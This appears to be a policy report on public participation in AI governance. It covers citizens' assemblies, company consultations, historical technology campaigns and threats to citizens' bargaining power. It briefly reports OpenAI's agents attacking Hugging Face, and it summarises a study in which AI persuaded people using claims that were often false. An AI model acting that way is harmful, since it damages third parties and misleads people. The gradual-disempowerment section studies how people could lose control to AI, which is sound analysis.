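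Suppose that 80 people fall into a group that worries about AI and 20 into a group that is enthusiastic about it. They all vote on two statements:

| Statement | Worried group | Enthusiasts | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should publish their safety tests | 60 of 80 agree | 15 of 20 agree | 75% | 61/82 × 16/22 = 0.54 |
| Governments should ban AGI | 78 of 80 agree | 2 of 20 agree | 80% | 79/82 × 3/22 = 0.13 |

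The ban has more support overall but scores about a quarter as high. This scoring method helps find rules that hardly anyone will resent, but it also lets a fifth of the participants block a proposal that nearly everyone else wants. If a government or company acted only on high-scoring statements, it would rarely have to consider the most divisive demands, including an end to AGI development.

### Input that AI companies run or pay for

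In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, used Polis for the public exercise on Claude's constitution that Garrison Lovely criticized. They collected 1,127 statements and more than 38,000 votes. The participants fell into two groups that agreed on most things. Researchers took the statements that scored well in both groups, merged similar ones and rewrote them as a "constitution" of 75 principles. About half of it overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written itself. The public's version put more weight on balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

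The researchers then trained two small models in the same way, one on each constitution. The two scored equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social characteristics tested, such as age and disability. So public input can shape a model without making it less capable. These were research models, but in 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a much longer document, written mainly by its own staff.

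OpenAI began in 2023 by giving ten outside teams $100,000 each to design democratic ways of deciding how AI systems should behave, and it said in advance that the results would not bind it. One team asked roughly 500 Americans how a chatbot should answer difficult requests, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and which values they thought wisest in each case. The main result inside OpenAI was a new team to collect public input.

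In August 2025 that team published its first large exercise. More than 1,000 people in 19 countries had ranked possible answers to controversial questions, and OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The rankings mostly matched the document, and where they didn't, staff considered changing it. They adopted some changes and rejected others, including one that would have allowed political content tailored to particular users. The company may well have been right to reject that change, since personalized propaganda could do a lot of harm, but the participants had no way to appeal.

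Meta has paid for "community forums" designed with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In October 2023, more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read briefing materials, discussed chatbots in small online groups and put questions to experts. Most thought it acceptable for chatbots to behave like humans and remember past conversations, as long as users knew. Meta said the results would inform its work but did not promise to follow them. The results also suited the company, which was then building chatbots with personalities.

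In all these cases, the company chose the question, which was about how a product should behave. The answers changed a few rules that affect millions of users, so the exercises had some value. But they resemble market research more than government, and none gave the public influence over decisions to train more powerful models.

### How much power participants had

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban policy, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* to distinguish real power from the appearance of it. Her ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win people over or adjust their attitudes. On the next three, which Arnstein called "tokenism", people receive information (informing), give their views (consultation), or advise officials, who still decide whether to follow the advice (placation). People share or hold the power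 to decide only on the top three rungs (partnership, delegated power and citizen control).

| Exercise | Promise to participants | Known effect | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPFL, 2025 | None from any government | None | Consultation |
| Belgium, 2024 | Officials would pass on the messages | None clearly traceable | Consultation |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | The council would respond | Council still considering | Placation |
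| Anthropic, 2023 | None binding | One principle for Claude 3 | Consultation |
| OpenAI grants, 2023 | Explicitly not binding | New methods and a new team | Consultation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Staff would review disagreements | Some changes to the Model Spec | Consultation |
| Meta, 2023 | Results would inform its work | None clearly traceable | Consultation |

Some of these placements are debatable. Petit and Oleart would probably put the Belgian panel on the bottom rung, as manipulation. A standing British assembly would reach placation if the government had to respond to its recommendations, and could go higher only if Parliament gave it decision-making power. The binding local votes on data centers belong near the top, although they cover much smaller questions. This is a weakness of Arnstein's scheme, which measures people's power over a decision but not the decision's importance.

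### Whether deliberation changes views

Members of the Belgian and Swiss assemblies became more favorable to AI as they learned about it, contrary to what many campaigners expect. The Belgian members answered the same questions before and after the panel, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
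| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |

At EPFL, members also reported a more favorable view of AI at the end, a statistically significant change. In Snohomish County, opinions shifted in both directions. A woman who had arrived hoping to stop the county's use of AI came to see its value for translation, and a software engineer who used AI every day began to give more weight to its social effects.

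Neither European assembly had a control group, and the change of speakers in Belgium may have affected the results there. Still, the Belgian members became less worried after starting with demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, in areas such as health and job placement. Nate Soares's audience at Harvard became more worried after he argued that AI could kill everyone. An informed public therefore won't necessarily oppose the companies, and whoever chooses the evidence greatly influences the result.

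Deliberation has changed opinions in an experiment with a control group. In 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues at Stanford brought 523 American voters to Texas for a weekend of discussion and compared them with similar voters who stayed at home. Republicans and Democrats who took part moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. The experiment was not about AI, but its results make it more likely that deliberation caused some of the change in Belgium.

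### Whether it changes policy

The best-known success comes from Ireland. In 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalizing abortion. Politicians put the question to a referendum, and two thirds of voters agreed the following year. In 2005, British Columbia also held a referendum on an assembly's proposal for a new voting system, which won almost 58% of the vote but needed 60%.

In France, President Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but then dropped or weakened many of them. The members rated the government's response at 3.3 out of 10. His promise was political and had no legal force. Snohomish County's council has made a similar promise, although only to respond.

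Governments have acted on many smaller assemblies. For a 2020 report, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collected 289 examples of deliberation by randomly selected citizens. It had results for only 55, and in about three quarters of those, authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations. Authorities probably followed the advice less often in the other cases, because officials have less reason to publicize advice they ignored. Most of the examples were about matters such as town planning, where the authority that asked for advice could act on it. No government that has held an assembly on AI controls the companies closest to building AGI.

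### Objections and replies

Even a perfectly random assembly of 40 people would have a margin of error of about 15 points, so a 60% vote doesn't show what most people would think after hearing the same evidence. Supporters reply that assemblies are useful for the reasons and compromises they produce, and that polls can measure support. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whose work Petit and Oleart discuss, raises a deeper objection by asking why millions of people who did not take part should defer to the conclusions of a few who did. This is hard to answer if the assembly makes the decision itself. Ireland avoided the problem by having voters decide on the assembly's proposals.

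Organizers can also steer the result through their choice of question and speakers, as Belgium shows. As a partial remedy, critics and supporters of the industry could each choose some of the speakers, and members could have the right to call others. The wording of the question matters just as much. An assembly asked "under what conditions, if any," companies may train more powerful models could answer "none," but the Belgian panel was not asked such a question. Someone still has to choose the wording, and a government that wants a particular result is unlikely to give up that choice.

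Assemblies are also slow. The Belgian organizers took four and a half months from sending the letters to presenting the results, and Snohomish County took a year from the council's vote to the final report. AI companies can release several models in that time. A standing assembly could respond faster because its members would already know the subject. But members who served for years would become less like the public they were supposed to represent, and lobbyists would have time to get to know them. Replacing a third of them every year would reduce both problems.

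The lack of binding force is the most serious weakness for anyone who wants to restrain powerful companies. A legislature could at least make it embarrassing to ignore an assembly by passing a law that requires ministers to answer each recommendation by a deadline or hold a referendum on it. When a company runs the exercise, no outsider can force it to act on the results, and it can stop consulting the public at any time.

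### Which AI questions suit an assembly

Some questions about AI suit an assembly much better than others. Xiyue's forum post *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026) separates four tasks. Assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, expertise and sometimes secrecy. They would also be too slow to choose a response during an emergency, but they could help set the limits on officials' powers in advance.

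The attack on Hugging Face shows how this division could work. An assembly of forty residents could not have traced what OpenAI's agents were doing, and meeting over several weekends would have been too slow for an emergency. But the residents could have discussed beforehand how dangerous a model's behavior must be before officials may switch the model off, how long it may stay off, and who must approve the decision. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act set such limits themselves. An assembly could also have examined afterward whether the company had told the public enough.

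The division is less neat in practice, because people can't decide how much risk to accept without some idea of its size, and experts disagree widely about AGI. An assembly could deal with this by making conditional recommendations. Its members might accept further training if independent evaluators put the chance of a catastrophe below some level, and want a halt if the evaluators could not agree. In 1976, a citizen board of ordinary residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, handled a comparable scientific dispute when it reviewed genetic research.

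## What earlier public campaigns against technologies achieved

The public has stopped, delayed or set conditions on several technologies that companies, governments or leading scientists wanted. Campaigns succeeded most clearly when a single authority close to the campaigners could decide the matter, and did worse when they needed Congress or a rival superpower to agree.

### Genetic research in Cambridge, 1976

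In 1976 Harvard planned a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. Some of its professors feared that a dangerous microbe could escape, and a local weekly newspaper took up the story. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written at the time, describes two hearings that Cambridge's city council held before overflow audiences. At the second, on July 7, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and set up a review board of residents.

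The board had seven members according to Cambridge Day and eight according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*. They included a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, and none had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, as a jury would. In January 1977 they advised the council to let the research go ahead under conditions. Cambridge adopted rules that went further than the federal guidelines. For example, they gave laboratory technicians a place on the committees overseeing the work, according to the National Library of Medicine.

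Mayor Alfred Vellucci had wanted to keep recombinant DNA research out of Cambridge. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reports that he was still objecting in 1981, when he cast the only vote against extending the city's rules to private companies. The rules outlasted the controversy, and the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) sets out a 1993 version with a permanent biosafety committee.

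Cambridge's rules evidently did not drive biotechnology companies away. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) argues that the city's ordinance, then the strictest of its kind in the country, helped to anchor the industry there. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* explains that clear rules reassured the lenders and developers who had to pay for laboratories. Companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so it is hard to say how much the rules attracted them.

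### Austria's finished nuclear plant

Austria built a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna, and never switched it on. Bayer reports in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* that in the early 1970s more than half of the people in the region favored the plant and most of the rest were indifferent. About 200 people joined a protest drive to the site in 1970, and by June 1977 several thousand did.

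The government accidentally helped its opponents. Ministers assumed that people disliked nuclear power because they knew too little about it, so in 1976 they organized public discussions with experts around the country. Opponents filled the halls and challenged the experts in front of the press.

The conservative People's Party then withdrew its support for the plant. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, did not want sole responsibility for opening it, so he called a referendum. By then the plant was complete and had all its permits. The anti-nuclear group PLAGE says in *The unique features about the Austrian people’s No to Zwentendorf NPP* that the strongest argument for opening it was the money already spent.

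On November 5, 1978, 50.5% of Austrian voters rejected the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, on a turnout of 64%. Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf* lists 1,606,308 votes against, which implies a margin of about 30,000. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month.

Bayer credits the movement with putting the issue on the agenda but thinks party politics decided the result. Polls had predicted a yes. The People's Party told its supporters to follow their consciences, and in its strongholds many stayed at home. Kreisky had also hinted that he might resign if he lost, which may have tempted some conservatives to vote no. The margin was so small that any of these factors, or the protests, could have decided the result.

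The victory could also have been reversed. The movement dissolved after the vote, and by the early 1980s polls showed a majority in favor of opening the plant. In March 1985 parliament voted 91 to 90 for a second referendum, far short of the two-thirds majority it had required. The Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 ended the argument within days. Austria put its ban into the constitution in 1999.

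### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze was far larger, but the states and cities it won over could not stop the arms race. In 1980, the researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. President Reagan's military buildup and his officials' talk of winning a nuclear war brought the campaign millions of supporters.

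On June 12, 1982, nearly a million people rallied in New York, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, or about 750,000 according to Macmillan's *Calling to Halt*. That fall, ten states held referendums on a nuclear freeze, and nine passed them. Some 18 million people voted, about 60% of them in favor, according to Nukewatch. But states have no authority over nuclear weapons, so the results were only advisory. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution, then voted later that month to release money for the new MX missile. The Senate rejected the freeze, and Reagan won reelection in a landslide in 1984.

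Historians disagree about what the movement achieved. Wittner calls it a success. In April 1982 Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and in 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. From 1985 he negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev, who said he had absorbed the demands of antiwar groups into his thinking. By the early 1990s both countries had stopped testing and were cutting their arsenals.

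Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace*, replies that Wittner gives the movement too much credit. The buildup continued, and the movement had lost its force before the 1984 election, well before the treaties. Reagan had already favored abolishing atomic weapons in 1945, so he did not need protesters to give him the idea. Peterson thinks support for the freeze was wide but shallow. In an April 1982 poll, 74% favored a freeze by both countries, yet 56% had no opinion of Reagan's own disarmament policies.

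Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* uses White House documents to show how seriously officials took the nuclear freeze campaign. One aide doubted that they could "totally neutralize" it, and another wanted to co-opt it by adopting its language. Maar argues that politicians won votes by supporting the freeze and then weakened it. In 1983 Reagan also redirected the campaign's momentum toward his Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles, which offered frightened voters a different kind of safety.

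There is good evidence that the nuclear freeze movement changed what Reagan said, and the movement may have made him keener to negotiate. There is much weaker evidence that it brought about the treaties, which also needed a Soviet leader who wanted them. The movement's influence is hard to judge partly because of who tells its story. Politics Outdoors' *Froze and reversed the arms race* (2026) says that movements get no credit unless organizers claim it, while Peterson notes that former activists wrote much of the freeze's history.

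### Genetically modified crops in Europe

American ships brought genetically modified (GM) soybeans to Europe in late 1996, a few months after the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef. Officials had assured the public that beef was safe, so people had little reason to trust their assurances about GM food. The opposition included environmental groups, small farmers and shoppers, and its size could not be measured by any single march or membership list. By 1999, several large supermarket chains were removing GM ingredients from their own products.

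After October 1998, the EU approved no new GM plants for several years. *Commission approves Syngenta's maize* (2004), published by GMWatch, a site that campaigns against GM food, reports that France and Greece led a call for a moratorium in June 1999, with support from Italy, Denmark and others. With Luxembourg, these countries had 30 of the 87 votes in the EU's council of ministers, and 26 were enough to block a qualified majority. The European Commission could have approved crops anyway when ministers were deadlocked, but it did not. People call the moratorium "de facto" because no law was ever passed to stop approvals.

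The EU's moratorium on GM approvals ended in 2004, after the EU had introduced strict rules on labeling and tracing GM products. The United States, Canada and Argentina had already complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had delayed approvals unduly. American officials said the moratorium had been based on politics, not on any health risk, according to Times Higher Education (2006). They had a good case, since the EU's own food safety authority was backing the crops it assessed. But the ruling did not affect the labeling rules, as Greens/EFA's *No GMOs in our fields or on our tables* points out.

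The ruling had little effect on what shops sold. According to Smith, 58% of Europeans in a survey published shortly before it thought GM food should not be encouraged. National governments kept their own bans, and in 2015 the EU gave them a clear right to do so. Over twenty years after the moratorium, European farmers grow only one GM crop commercially, a type of maize, mostly in Spain, but they feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soy.

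### Data privacy in the United States

Congress has still not passed a comprehensive privacy law, although Americans have wanted stricter privacy rules for a long time. The Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for an online privacy law in 2000. In 2018, people learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, and senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg on live television. In 2023, Pew Research Center found that 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of what companies do with personal data and 7% wanted less.

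Congress came closest to passing a national privacy law in 2022, when a House committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have overridden most state privacy laws, so California's leaders objected, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, did not bring it to a vote. The Democrat who chaired the relevant Senate committee thought the bill's enforcement provisions were too weak. Another attempt collapsed in 2024, when Republican leaders objected and the House committee canceled its meeting on the bill. Nearly everyone involved said they wanted a law, but they could not agree on whether it should override state laws or whether people should be able to sue. Most voters did not follow these disputes closely enough to punish anyone for the failure.

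The same public opinion had a more direct route to legislation in California, where citizens can put proposed laws on the ballot. In 2018 a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, gathered over 600,000 signatures to put a privacy law to voters. Legislators passed their own law within about a week so that he would withdraw his. About 20 states now have broad privacy laws.

### Four conditions

Four conditions could help explain these results: a harm that people can see, a single point of decision, a divided elite, and an available substitute for the technology.

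| Case | Visible harm | Single point of decision | Divided elite | Available substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | Only feared | Yes, the city council | Yes, scientists | Partly, safer experiments | Lasting safety rules |
| Zwentendorf | Only feared, until Chernobyl | Yes, a referendum | Yes, the main parties | Yes, hydropower and coal | Lasting ban |
| GM crops | Only feared | Mostly, EU approval | Yes, governments | Yes, ordinary crops | Six-year halt, few crops since |
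| Nuclear freeze | Not since 1945 | No, two superpowers | Yes, the parties | Yes, existing weapons | No freeze, but later treaties |
| Data privacy | Yes, but scattered | No, both chambers and the president | Yes, over the terms | Partly, other kinds of advertising | No federal law |
| AGI | Some | No | Yes | Partly | Undecided |

Visible harm does not explain which campaigns succeeded. The three that won the decision they sought, or something close to it, were driven by fear alone. The privacy campaign, which had the most documented harm, including identity theft after data breaches, produced no federal law. Harm may matter more for keeping a victory, since Austrians were becoming more supportive of nuclear power until Chernobyl.

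Elites were divided in every case, including the campaigns that failed, so a divided elite did not guarantee success either. But some of the victories would have been unlikely without one. Kreisky, for example, would probably not have called a referendum if the People's Party had kept supporting the plant.

Of these conditions, having a single point of decision best fits the campaigns' results. Opponents of Zwentendorf had to win one vote on one nuclear plant, while the freeze campaign had to persuade a president, a Senate and the Soviet government. But five hand-picked cases cannot prove that this condition matters most.

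Elites are clearly divided over AGI. Over 1,200 AI company employees have asked for the means to slow down, and supporters of OpenAI and Anthropic have funded opposing candidates. The harm is partly visible. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, but nobody was hurt, and most people in the focus groups had not heard of the attack.

AGI also has a partial substitute. Existing chatbots and specialized systems, such as those that predict protein shapes, could provide many of its promised benefits. But they would not satisfy generals who think China is about to have AGI, or investors who have paid for its development.

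No single decision controls AGI, because several companies in at least two countries make separate decisions about each model. Governments could centralize control more. The FRONTIER Act would let one American official suspend a model, and nearly all of the most advanced chips depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The public currently has no vote on AGI like the one on Zwentendorf.

### International competition

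Austria could give up nuclear power whatever its neighbors did. It had hydropower and could import electricity, and a Swiss reactor did not make Austria weaker. A country that gave up AGI while a rival built it might lose income and military power. *Silicon Sovereigns* notes that governments outside the EU have been wary of new AI laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage.

The nuclear freeze campaign is the closest precedent, because its organizers also faced a race. They asked the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze together so that nobody could accuse them of wanting the United States to disarm alone. Stop the AI Race similarly asked each company to pause only if the others did. Americans liked the idea of a freeze, but the White House could still argue that the Soviets were ahead and that a freeze would preserve their lead. A pause in AI development would be harder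 to verify than a nuclear freeze, because satellites could photograph missile silos, while a training run can look like any other work in a data center.

Earlier attempts at international control are not encouraging. Between the world wars, campaigners wanted an international body to control aviation, and after 1945 others wanted one for atomic energy. According to *Silicon Sovereigns*, both efforts failed, although more modest oversight of civil aviation and nuclear power followed.

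Countries do sometimes drop out of a race, however. In 1971 Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner while Britain, France and the Soviet Union were building theirs. Opponents had campaigned against the noise of sonic booms, the pollution and the cost. Supporters warned that the United States would lose its lead in aviation, but only 14 Concordes flew for airlines, and Boeing went on selling ordinary jets around the world. The warning was wrong because there was little to gain from supersonic airliners. A country that dropped out of developing AGI would also lose little if AGI turned out to be less useful than its developers claim, but its government would have to decide before it knew how useful AGI would be.

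### Choosing cases by their success

Campaigners naturally remember the campaigns that won, but choosing cases by their results can mislead researchers, as the political scientist Barbara Geddes showed in 1990. Suppose 20 out of 100 campaigns succeed, and the elite is divided in 18 of the 20 successes and 72 of the 80 failures. Campaigns then succeed 20% of the time whether the elite is divided (18 of 90) or not (2 of 10), but someone who studied only the successes could wrongly conclude that a divided elite helps campaigns win.

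The size of the protests does not explain why Austria's campaign against nuclear power won before France's. In July 1977 about 60,000 people marched against the Superphénix reactor at Creys-Malville, many times the number who had gone to Zwentendorf the month before. Police killed one protester. France held no referendum and finished the reactor, which ran on and off until 1997, when a government that included the Greens decided to close it.

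Broader comparisons of protest movements show less influence on policy than the famous cases suggest. In a 2004 book, Marco Giugni examined two decades of environmental, antinuclear and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland. He found that protest seldom changed policy by itself and worked mainly when movements had both public opinion and political allies on their side. Peace movements, which challenged governments on national security, had the least success. Campaigns over AGI may face the same difficulty, since governments increasingly treat it as a national security issue.

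### The costs of stopping a technology

Austria spent 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion, on a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf that it never used. That total includes maintenance and winding up the company, according to the plant's *After the referendum*. A coal-fired plant opened nearby in the 1980s and burned coal until 2019. Coal smoke causes deaths that rarely make the news. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) estimated that Germany's closure of nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution from replacement power shortened lives.

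A public veto can also harm people who had no say in it. American industry groups said the European moratorium cost exporters about $300 million a year, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg blames European attitudes for discouraging African governments from allowing GM crops. In 2002 Zambia refused American GM maize during a food shortage, partly out of concern for its exports to Europe.

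The largest claim is about Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to prevent the vitamin A deficiency that blinds and kills children. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014) estimated that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over about a decade because of the delay in growing it. Their estimate assumes the rice was ready and that opposition held it back. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that breeders were still struggling to produce a variety that yielded well, so activists were probably responsible for only part of the loss.

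A nuclear freeze in 1982 might have made later disarmament harder. It would have left the Soviet Union's new missiles in Europe and kept out the American ones that Reagan later traded for them. The 1987 treaty eliminated both and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019.

None of this shows that the public was wrong each time. Austria avoided the risk of a nuclear accident and the problem of storing the waste, and nobody can observe the disasters that a veto prevents. A halt to AGI could delay treatments for people who are ill now, or prevent a catastrophe much worse than any of these harms.

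The Cambridge moratorium was one of the least disruptive. It stopped only the riskier experiments, for about seven months, and from the start the city had a board working on the terms for resuming them. Still, according to Gizmodo, the controversy led Tom Maniatis, a young Harvard biologist who later developed important methods for isolating genes, to move his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor.

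## Whether citizens keep their bargaining power as AI advances

The campaigns against earlier technologies faced governments and companies that needed people to work, pay taxes and buy things. If AGI could do most of the work, they might need people less, and a campaign that would succeed in 2027 could fail in 2037. This is the main reason to think the public has to act early. Lazar and Pascal warn that people who do not shape the pursuit of AGI now may miss the chance.

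### Why governments and companies need people

People can put pressure on governments and companies by withholding things they provide. AI could weaken each kind of pressure in a different way:

| What people provide | How they can use it | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Strike or resign | Machines do the work |
| Taxes | Refuse to pay, or earn less | Revenue comes from AI profits |
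| Military and police service | Refuse orders | Surveillance and weapons need fewer people |
| Spending | Boycott | People without wages have less to withhold |
| Votes | Remove officials | The right remains, but AI influences voters and officials |

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes explicit pressure, such as voting and boycotts, from the implicit pressure that comes from being needed. A government that wants a productive economy has a reason to build schools even if no voter asks for them, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit pressure may matter more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

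### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. AI that replaced labor would remove the first reason and weaken the second.

Drago and Laine model their argument on the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer citizens and worse governments. A government that lives on oil revenue gains little by educating people it does not need to tax. They expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil runs out and people still have to pump it. Parents might still want human teachers, they say, but the government would have no financial reason to pay for schools. A country that taxed its AI companies to support everyone else could fall behind countries that did not.

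According to *The Intelligence Curse*, one warning sign that citizens are losing bargaining power would be governments coming to depend on AI companies for revenue as heavily as Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil. The paper reports that oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, while taxes on companies made up 11.5% in the average OECD country in 2022.

An example shows how the incentives change. Suppose a country has ten million workers who earn $60,000 each, and the government taxes wages and profits at 30%. AI then doubles the size of the economy but replaces most of the workers, and five AI companies receive half of all profits.

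| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $600 billion | $200 billion |
| Profits of the five AI companies | $0 | $900 billion |
| Other profits | $400 billion | $900 billion |
| Tax revenue | $300 billion | $600 billion |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 10% |
| Share from the five AI companies | 0% | 45% |

Each AI company now pays $54 billion in tax, almost as much as all ten million workers together. If one threatens to move abroad, the government risks losing 9% of its revenue. The government also gains less from investing in workers. A training program that costs $6 billion a year and raises wages by 5% used to bring in $9 billion in tax, but now brings in only $3 billion.

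However, the government could compensate all the workers without raising tax rates, because they have lost $280 billion in take-home pay while tax revenue has risen by $300 billion. Whether it would do so depends on how much the workers' votes still count.

### If the rich no longer need the economy

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes, without a formal model, a more extreme version that he calls a "tail risk", an unlikely but disastrous outcome. He says European elites gave up some wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they feared unrest, which would have endangered them and stopped their factories. If machines ran the factories and helped to suppress unrest, he argues, elites would have less reason to support public education, health care or democracy.

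Drago and Laine expect governments to fund themselves by taxing AI companies, but Carvalho thinks they might struggle to collect enough. Governments would then have to make a deal with the AI companies, which would gain power over government spending. Carvalho also imagines a rich family that converts its car factory to make robots, which grow the family's food and clean its house. The family no longer sells anything, so there are no transactions to tax.

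That last step is hard to believe. Robots need advanced chips, which no family can make at home, and a government can tax land and buildings even if their owner sells nothing. But Carvalho also cites good evidence that AI can weaken protest. Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases helped reduce unrest. It is less clear how well such systems would work in a country with independent courts and a free press.

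### Gradual disempowerment

In Carvalho's scenario, a small elite ends up in control, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose power even if nobody, human or AI, set out to take it. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that let AI make faster decisions. A government that kept human analysts and officials might fall behind its rivals. Each decision to use AI could be sensible, but together they would leave people with little influence. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to recommend and draft laws and to explain existing ones.

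People could defend themselves by using the institutions they still control to protect the others. For instance, voters could have the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on the government for their living, while the government no longer depended on them for taxes. The workers in the example above would still lack bargaining power, even though they got their money back.

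Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting what AI systems may own. But they expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because companies would have more reason to evade them as AI became more valuable.

The evidence for gradual disempowerment is mostly historical analogy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. One way to test the argument is to watch labor's share of national income. Kulveit and colleagues say the American share has stayed at about 60% for over a century. Carvalho says labor's share has fallen dramatically, but he blames offshoring and weaker unions. Neither paper shows that AI has reduced labor's share.

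### Influence over opinion

Citizens could keep their votes and still lose influence if AI companies, or campaigns that used their models, became much better at changing people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared how persuasive AI and skilled people are. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 text conversations.

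In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

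| Persuader | Average change in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

As coaching, 43 of the debaters practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still lost.

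The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could provide. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

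In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A campaign would therefore have to reach people shortly before a vote or talk to them repeatedly. It would also have to get them to talk. The researchers paid participants for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and most voters probably wouldn't give a political chatbot that much time. The study also didn't test spoken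 conversation or persuasion by friends, where people may do better.

Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasive AI could help rich campaigns most, or help small groups compete with them. Even if everyone had access to the same models, the companies that built them could decide which positions the models would argue for. This matters most when the vote is about the companies themselves, as in a referendum on AI regulation, where one side could depend on models built by its opponents.

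### Whether AI is like oil

Oil has not harmed every country that found it. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine reply that few countries are governed as well as Norway. A commenter on the forum post *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that good institutions made the difference.

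Some researchers doubt that oil harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that oil did hold back democracy after the 1970s, when governments took control of their oil from foreign companies and began to keep more of the revenue.

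Not all autocracies that depend on oil neglect their people. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about at least Saudi Arabia and Oman. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, according to research that Drago and Laine quote.

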